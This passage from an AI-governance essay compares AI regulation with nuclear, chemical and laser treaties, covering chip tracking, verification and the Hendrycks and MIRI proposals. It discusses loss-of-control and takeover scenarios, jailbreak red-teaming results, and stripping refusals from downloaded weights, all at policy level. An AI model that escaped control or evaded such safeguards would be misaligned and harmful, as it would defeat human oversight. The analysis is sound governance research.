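| Fast change | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| The gravest harm is still a forecast | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention |

### Chips are easier to count than to trace

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. As Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), both are dual-use, expensive to make, measurable and available from only a few suppliers. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips below 14 nanometres. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. The laser protocol offers no model for monitoring chips or data centres, since its parties count nothing and its ban depends on what a weapon's designers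 intended.

Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Inspectors would therefore have few owners to visit, but the United States would have to open far more computing power to inspection than any other country.

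Tracing chips after their sale has gone badly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Customs records suggest that some may have passed through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Like the IAEA's "material unaccounted for", this gap suggests that something is wrong but doesn't show where the missing goods are.

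Estimates of the number of smuggled chips differ by more than a factor of five, whereas the IAEA can put Iran's missing uranium at about 441 kg. This comparison slightly exaggerates how much harder chips are to count, because Iran had declared its uranium under safeguards and smugglers don't declare their chips. But even China's total supply is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad.

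CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location checks as a leading proposal for stopping chip smuggling. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within four milliseconds proves the chip is within about 600 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of these servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

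The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists these "ping" checks as an acceptable method, alongside on-site audits and certificates from the company that controls the chips. The American chip industry's trade association has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing.

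The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defence act. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a set of tighter chip restrictions for that act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the bill's audits are "periodic", and that an owner who can predict an audit can move the evidence first.

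Inspectors would learn less from even a perfect count of chips than they do from measuring uranium. About 25 kg of uranium-235 is enough for one bomb, and that amount will be the same in ten years, but nobody knows how many chips it takes to make a dangerous model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collected proposals for the amount of training computation above which a treaty should apply. They ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference.

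Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI inspectors could try to examine the model itself, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful outcomes before they happen. Research on how neural networks work internally has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

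### A product that companies want to sell

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest match to AI in civilian value, because it put inspectors into an industry that supplies almost every other industry. The Seabed Treaty is the worst match, because nuclear launchers on the ocean floor had no civilian use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the biggest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026. Epoch AI also finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading AI labs, so a rule covering every chip would affect many companies that have never trained an advanced model.

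AI differs most from chemical weapons in what a treaty would require the industry to give up. Chemical companies could support the Chemical Weapons Convention because poison gas earned them almost nothing. An AI treaty would be most likely to restrict a company's most capable model, which is often its main product.

The chemical convention also offers a way to deal with private developers, because it binds governments, which then have to regulate their own companies. An AI treaty could start with a handful of large companies, while the OPCW has to choose from several thousand plants to inspect.

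AI companies understand their models much better than any ministry does. Gupta and Reddie (2026) warn in *The LLM Mirage* that when regulators measure assets that a few companies control, those companies gain influence over what counts as evidence and what counts as a risk. Chemical companies also helped set the thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the governments they dealt with had made poison gas themselves and could judge what the companies told them.

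### Copying, speed and harm that nobody has seen yet

Nuclear accounting can detect the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the material is missing from the inventory. The same method doesn't work for a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. Ansari notes that theft of the largest models may be easier to notice because they can reach terabytes in size. This doesn't help when the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

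Publication also spreads AI abilities quickly. According to Epoch AI, openly available models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, even with spies inside the American project.

A. Q. Khan's network sold Libya a nuclear bomb design, which is as easy to copy as any other document, but Libya never managed to produce the uranium for a bomb. Controls on AI chips rest on similar reasoning to controls on nuclear material, since training a large model takes an enormous number of chips. Chip controls are much weaker against someone who already has the model's weights, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

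The weapons banned by the Chemical Weapons Convention are slightly more like AI on this point, because the recipe for mustard gas has been public for about a century. The best parallel is dangerous bacteria, which are outside the five treaties, because a laboratory can grow them from a tiny sample.

AI also changes much faster than the weapons in the older treaties. The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to figures Ansari cites. If that continued, training the largest models in five years would take about a thousand times as much computation as a threshold set to cover only today's largest models. Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so the threshold would cover more harmless models and still miss some capable small ones.

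The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 22 years to change their lists of chemicals for the first time. They could take that long because the general purpose criterion, which depends on intent, covered new poisons as soon as they were invented. The NPT has no such provision. It defines nuclear-weapon states by a date in 1967, and its safeguards depend on quantities set by physics, which don't change.

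The laser protocol is the nearest precedent for making AI rules before much harm is visible. Governments agreed to it in 1995, when they knew of only a few suspected injuries, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention came after the gas attacks of the First World War and Halabja. The comparison is limited because experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, while nobody in 1995 doubted that a laser could burn out a retina. The dispute then was about whether armies would use one for that.

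The Harvard Sussex Program's *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention* (2025), a statement to the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, argued that AI's effects would extend beyond the laboratory because people also use it for communication, transport and planning. Someone attempting a poison attack needs help with those tasks as well as with the chemistry.

### Lessons from five agreements

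*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to learn from several agreements at once. It compares the IAEA, the OPCW, the convention against biological weapons, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear forces, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls. For each, it examines the purpose, the powers, how members make decisions, and a case of suspected cheating.

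They mainly conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification. As a contrast, they cite the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed more than 50,000 people and came to light only through defectors. They also recommend giving the leading AI countries extra weight. The IAEA reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and an AI body could do something similar for the United States and China. Finally, they advise hiring strong technical staff, sharing the technology's benefits with members, and settling early who will enforce the rules.

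Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Wasil and colleagues list the OPCW's right to make challenge inspections among the powers that made such agreements effective, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that states have never used these inspections. Wasil and colleagues also treat shared benefits as a reason to join, but the NPT research described earlier suggests that few countries joined for the technology.

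Later authors have mostly accepted the lesson about verification and tried to identify what verification would require. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models and proposes 11 mechanisms for governing computing power, including limits built into chips, a worldwide registry and production quotas.

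Ansari then reviewed 20 verification mechanisms and put six at the core of a multilateral treaty. Only two of the six, on-site inspection and control of chipmaking equipment, are largely ready. The other four still need research, including meters that count a chip's calculations and mathematical proof of how a company trained a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also finds most of the tools immature, but argues that several imperfect ones could work well together.

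Governments may have limited time to get meters built into chips. They can impose such features only while a few companies make the chips, and Ansari expects that leverage to fade between about 2032 and 2036. Ansari also cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. Judging by the Huawei figures, China's factories do not seem to be catching up quickly. Progress in spreading training across many sites may be more pressing, since start-ups have already trained models with up to ten billion parameters (individual weights) across several continents over ordinary internet connections.

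### The case for and against the nuclear analogy

Most of this literature starts from nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports, and followed up their references. She excluded works that mention the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and works that recommend nothing for AI.

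She sorts the works by the problem they address:

- **The early years of a technology.** One study found that Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the wartime bomb project, and concluded that an AI developer can't count on a long lead in which to work on safety.
- **Strategy between rivals.** Some authors adapt nuclear deterrence. In one proposal, countries would hold each other back from superintelligence by threatening one another's data centres.
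- **International institutions.** Many authors discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of them stress that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material.
- **Safety rules at home.** Nuclear regulators make operators show that risks stay below a set level, and several authors want the same for AI.

Critics reject the comparison because nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. The CNAS report by Scharre and Lamberth describes the same objection from sceptics of military AI treaties, who expect a technology with civilian origins to be exceptionally hard to control. Other critics point out that private companies lead AI development and that experts disagree about the risks.

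Hatz accepts the differences between nuclear technology and AI but argues that the analogy is still useful. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, and it makes ambitious proposals respectable, because governments once seriously discussed international control of atomic energy. It also provides warnings, including some that come from the differences. If a method worked for uranium because uranium is a physical material, it probably won't work for model weights.

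This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, since similarities and differences both count as lessons. Her sample also can't show how often the analogy is useful, because she chose works that had already used it to make recommendations.

The critics, in turn, don't account for chemistry, which is also a general-purpose technology. 193 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends inspectors into chemical plants. They could accept this because the treaty restricts only certain uses of chemistry.

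### A general purpose criterion for AI

Under an AI version of that rule, an AI system might count as a weapon unless its holder intends it for permitted purposes and its abilities and scale fit those purposes. Negotiators would have to agree on the forbidden purposes, such as designing nerve agents or shutting down another country's power grid.

Such a rule would not go out of date whenever chips improved, and it would cover small systems that a limit on computing power would miss. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukrainian forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an advanced Nvidia chip. Whether or not armies should be free to use such models, their size is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

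A drug company might use a model that proposes new molecules and predicts how toxic each would be, so that it can discard the poisonous ones. Someone who reversed the scoring could use the same model to search for poisons. Gupta and Reddie report that researchers have done this, and that the researchers' system produced thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of which were not on any government watchlist.

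The law handles this case well. The company's purpose is peaceful, so its model is legal. A military laboratory that reverses the scoring to develop a weapon breaks both the rule and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing chemical weapons by any method. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* describes a series of meetings that the OPCW has started on AI and the convention.

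Inspection is harder to apply to AI. If a state stores far more thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, than its dye makers need, inspectors can tell from the quantity that something is wrong. But an AI model is no larger after it has designed a thousand poisons. The laboratory doesn't have to buy anything unusual to produce those designs, and it can undo the small software change it made before an inspection.

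The inspector could ask to see what the computers have been doing. Ansari cites a result showing that, in cooperative data centres, software can already distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy. But this doesn't reveal the purpose of the work. To learn that, the inspector would currently have to read the user's code or data, which for a drug company means its most valuable secrets.

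A general chatbot adds another difficulty, because its maker may intend only peaceful uses while one customer among millions is planning a poisoning. A seller of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, can at least ask what the buyer wants it for, but a developer who publishes a model's weights has no contact with the people who download them.

Because intent is hard to prove, Gupta and Reddie also define a system as weaponised if it has the "objective immediate capability" to cause serious harm, whatever its developer intended. They exempt a crop-monitoring model because it would need substantial retraining before it could identify military targets.

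The drug company's model needs hardly any change, so it seems to fall on the wrong side of that line even though its owner is honest. A rule that restricts it is no longer based on purpose. The chemical convention lets factories make plastics from phosgene although phosgene can kill, whereas a strict capability rule would restrict a medical tool because of what somebody else might do with it. Such a rule would also rely on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice build a weapon.

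The chemical convention combines a purpose test with schedules of chemicals. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, and the purpose determines whether what they find is legal. AI negotiators could copy this arrangement, replacing the schedules with limits on computing power and tests for dangerous abilities. Gupta and Reddie propose something similar, with hardware limits adjusted according to the results of such tests. The reversed drug model would probably still escape these controls. It is too small for any likely limit on computing power, and a test would catch it only if the laboratory submitted it. Other governments would most likely learn of it from someone who had worked at the laboratory, just as they learned of the Soviet biological programme from people who had worked on it.

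## Do these treaties show that AI rules need no fear of losing control?

A drug-discovery model that helps someone find new poisons is under human control the whole time. It gives its users what they ask for, and making it follow their wishes more closely would only speed up the search. Twentieth-century governments wrote treaties about dangers of this sort, which suggests an argument about AI:

1. States have bound themselves by treaty to restrict technologies that did harm only when their operators decided.
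2. Their main reasons were misuse, stability and sovereignty.
3. Those reasons can also apply to an AI system that obeys its users.
4. Binding international rules on AI can therefore be justified even if alignment turns out to be easy.

Five treaties show that states have restricted controllable technologies, even if human control over them was never perfect. The claim about why states did so is also sound, provided we add that they wanted to keep a military advantage and acknowledge that fear of accidental nuclear war helped the case for the NPT.

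No old treaty can show that the same reasons apply to AI, because that depends on what AI can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes an unusually full case that they do apply. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded a data company. The threats the paper lists include loss of control, but also rival states and terrorists whose AI works exactly as they want.

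Their example of misuse is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with little expertise that killed 13 people by releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. With step-by-step help from an AI system, a similar group could do much more harm. On stability, they worry about AI that could find submarines in the open ocean, because nuclear powers rely on hidden submarines to retaliate. On sovereignty, they expect that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, could dictate terms to everyone else. These are forecasts, but none depends on the AI disobeying anyone.

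The treaties support a modest conclusion, that states sometimes restrict a technology even when they don't fear losing control of it. Few people deny this. A more serious objection is that AI is so valuable that only the fear of losing control of it could persuade powerful governments to give any of it up. The treaties don't answer this objection, because none of them required the most powerful states to give up anything they valued that much.

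### Narrow bans and a general halt

All five treaties leave most of the underlying technology alone. Chemical companies still make poisonous chemicals, the NPT guarantees access to nuclear energy, and armies still use lasers. By analogy, the treaties support AI rules that forbid particular uses, such as designing nerve agents or letting software decide to launch a nuclear missile. They are much less relevant to a halt to the development of more capable AI in general.

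Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, have drafted a halt of this kind in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, because better methods would undermine the limit on computation. People could keep using existing models, but the limit on new ones is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

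Supporters of a halt can point to precedents for parts of it. The NPT forbids only bombs, but its safeguards cover all the peaceful nuclear material in a non-nuclear state, so inspections can cover much more than a treaty bans. For numerical limits, Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Those limits applied to weapons, however, and a training run has no separate military part to cap, since it may produce a single model that can both tutor students and hack computers skillfully.

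This is a good reason to think narrow rules might fail for AI, but it doesn't make a broad rule easier to agree on. The closest historical attempt to control a whole technology was the Baruch Plan, which governments never adopted. Hendrycks and colleagues class that plan as "high control" and prefer a middle course, with the IAEA and the OPCW as historical models.

### An obedient weapon is worth more

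Governments gave up some weapons partly because they couldn't control them well enough. Gas blew back on the soldiers who released it, and nobody could service a bomb in orbit. Nuclear missiles in silos were far more dependable, and the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs. If engineers solve alignment, AI will become more dependable too, and governments will have less reason to give it up.

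A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could affect a treaty. Suppose a government values winning the race to superintelligence at 10, losing control of the system at −100, and staying out of the race at 0. If *p* is the chance of losing control, building the system is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is positive when *p* is below about 9 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, the government would stay out even without a treaty. If alignment research cuts the risk to 5 per cent, the government will want to build, and a treaty would have to stop it.

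The government will accept much more risk if it expects that staying out would let a rival win. If it values a rival's win at −50, it will build whenever *p* is below about 55 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this kind of reasoning. They compare it with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and contrast it with the caution of the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

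Easy alignment would thus leave the reasons for a treaty in place but make governments less willing to sign one. If everyone believed that AI would escape the control of whoever built it, nobody would expect to win the race, and rivals would share an interest in stopping. Scher and colleagues therefore regard the apparent incentives to cheat on their agreement as an illusion, but those incentives would be real if AI obeyed its builders.

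The best reply is that an obedient system is also more frightening in a rival's hands, so the demand for limits should grow too. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences that might have worked, because each worried about the other's. But fear of what others might do with the bomb also produced the NPT, which let the strongest countries keep their own nuclear weapons. The leading AI powers would probably agree more readily to keep advanced AI from everyone else than to restrain themselves.

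### Did the treaties need a horror first?

Someone could also object that governments act only after a disaster. The NPT came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Chemical Weapons Convention after Ypres and Halabja. AI has not yet caused anything comparable.

The bans on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed, and on blinding lasers, show that a treaty doesn't always require a disaster first. Earlier disasters helped somewhat, since everybody in 1967 knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, and the campaign against lasers recalled the soldiers blinded by gas. These three bans also covered weapons that armies did not badly want. None of the five treaties restricted a technology that the leading powers valued highly and that had not yet done visible harm, so an AI treaty that did so would be the first of its kind.

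An AI-assisted attack could be terrible and still leave governments able to respond with a treaty, as they did after Halabja. A full loss of control over a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to respond, which is why Scher and colleagues want the agreement in place first. A disaster may therefore build political support for rules against misuse, but a treaty against losing control cannot safely wait for one.

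### Two proposals with different reasons

*Superintelligence Strategy* and the draft by Scher and colleagues both draw lessons from nuclear history, but their reasons for restraint lead to very different proposals.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | Stability and misuse, with loss of control as a further threat | Loss of control |
| What it would stop | Any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI; access for terrorists and pariah states | All training above a fixed limit, by anybody |
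| Main means | Threats of sabotage, and controls on chips and model weights | A treaty led by the United States and China, with inspectors |
| Effect of solving alignment | Most of the plan still applies | The case for a long halt becomes much weaker |

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that powerful states will not let a rival get far ahead in AI, because a rival that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and "if the rival state retains control and the AI is powerful, survival is threatened" too. They expect states to respond with spying, then covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and in the worst case missile strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

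Their plan is therefore only a weak case for binding rules. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify it, and they say deterrence can work "without lengthy treaty negotiations". They give formal agreements a supporting role, such as a promise not to put data centres in bunkers, which they compare to the 1972 limits on missile defences. They also expect the threat of sabotage to help states demand inspections. Recent events in Iran suggest otherwise, since inspectors lost access to its enrichment sites after Israel and the United States bombed them.

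Non-proliferation is the part of the plan closest to the five treaties. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and keep them from terrorists and hostile small states, while the great powers kept their own. They say that the NPT united the powers to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. The treaty is mostly about states, but its safeguards make theft easier to notice. Other governments would probably complain about inequality, as they do about the NPT.

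Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover". They say people with other worries could support it too, since it would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and the risk of war. The ABM Treaty shows that people can indeed support one text for different reasons. But Scher and colleagues also write that humanity could probably survive the other dangers, and that bans are usually a poor way to deal with a dangerous technology. A halt that they think might last for decades would be hard to defend without the fear of losing control.

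Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the NPT's and cite the laser protocol as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous new technology. The protocol is a good precedent for acting early, but it bans only use and transfer, not development. Scher and colleagues generally don't overstate their precedents. They think earlier treaties show that states can set up similar mechanisms, and they treat whether those mechanisms would work for AI as a separate question.

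Their draft can also tolerate less cheating than the older treaties. The NPT has been useful even though four nuclear-armed states are now outside it, and states destroyed huge stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention while Syria was cheating. But if one superintelligent system anywhere could kill everyone, a treaty that stopped nine projects out of ten would still fail. The draft therefore goes further than any of the five treaties. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before withdrawing. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a forbidden project, even one run by a state that had not joined, and the other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Both proposals therefore ultimately depend on threats of force, which the texts of the five treaties do not authorise.

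### When would the rules end?

The reason for a rule also affects how long it should last. Suppose governments cap the size of AI models only because they fear losing control of them. They would no longer need the cap once engineers could show that larger models can be controlled safely. They would still need a ban on using AI to design nerve agents, because a perfectly obedient model would design them for anyone who asked.

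Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such a cap could end. He distinguishes a relaxation condition, which allows the limit to rise, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. None of the older agreements he surveyed, including the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, states particular conditions under which its purpose is fulfilled and all its rules lapse. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early.

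Finke then rates possible conditions for an AI agreement by how accurately they track the risk, how easily states could verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties used them. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race as soon as it expires. An absence of AI accidents and attacks would be weak evidence that larger models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could stage an incident. Progress in safety research tracks the risk best, but governments would have to agree on what counts as enough.

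Because nobody can yet say what would be enough, Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties can't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave on four months' notice, compared with the twelve months that Scher and colleagues propose. The shorter notice is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

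Rules against misuse may not have to last for ever. Finke wants the conditions for relaxing the cap to cover catastrophic misuse as well as AI that escapes control. He discusses one possible test, in which paid testers try to make a model produce harmful answers. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. A model that passed a much harder test might justify looser rules, just as a cure for laser injuries would narrow the ban on blinding lasers.

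Alignment might also help a little with misuse, because a company that can reliably give a model the goals it chooses can make the model refuse to help poisoners. This would stop some customers, but not a government that trains a model for its own weapons programme or someone who downloads a model's weights and trains the refusals away.

A rule based on loss of control might also be harder to end than it seems. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would prohibit the riskiest development until adequate control mechanisms exist, but governments would decide what is adequate. A state that wanted to race would have a strong incentive to declare the problem solved. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their halt, including years of success in alignment research and an established expert consensus. They also want strong controls on misuse, and say that leaders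 might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power, so even a treaty that began with the fear of losing control could continue for other reasons.

The legal duty to halt would also not lapse automatically once researchers solved alignment. Finke notes that the general law of treaties lets a state leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if, among other conditions, the parties did not foresee the change. Everyone who signed a halt on these grounds would be hoping for a solution, so a state could hardly call it unforeseen. Negotiators who want the halt to end at that point would have to write that into the treaty.

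### What governments agreed about AI in 2026

Official diplomacy on AI has so far produced little that resembles either proposal. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay "under human control", while President Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI unchanged, according to Mills (2026), *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

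The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). A week later neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance 2026), a brief item from a news aggregator, also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but doesn't say what they are.

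Bessent and the White House now say "superintelligence" where most people would say "AI". The Shenzhen understanding therefore shouldn't be read as a deal about superintelligence as Scher and colleagues define it, AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

One treaty already deals with AI itself. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Governments drafted these binding rules without relying on a fear that AI will escape. However, the duties are broad, and the convention leaves out national defence, while the five older treaties dealt with military uses.

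The table sorts these efforts and the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva by rationale. The governments gave few explicit reasons for the two US–Chinese agreements, so those entries are partly inferred.

| Agreement or talks | Legal force | Main rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding on states that ratify it | Misuse, including by governments |
| US–Chinese incident channel (September 2026) | No limits on AI | Stability; possibly loss of control |
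| US–Chinese understanding on military AI (November 2026) | Informal | Stability and loss of control |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Undecided | Misuse, and human control over killing |

These efforts often address human control, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with alignment. A general might want a person to approve a major strike even if the software followed orders perfectly, because two such systems could respond to each other's attacks faster than anyone could intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "flash war", after the 2010 stock market crash in which prices collapsed within minutes. They think human approval is more important for attacks that could escalate than for minor engagements, and Bessent's reference to "major military actions" makes a similar distinction.

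The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Governments can set up arrangements like these without deciding whether AI is likely to escape control, and without giving up any system they want to build.
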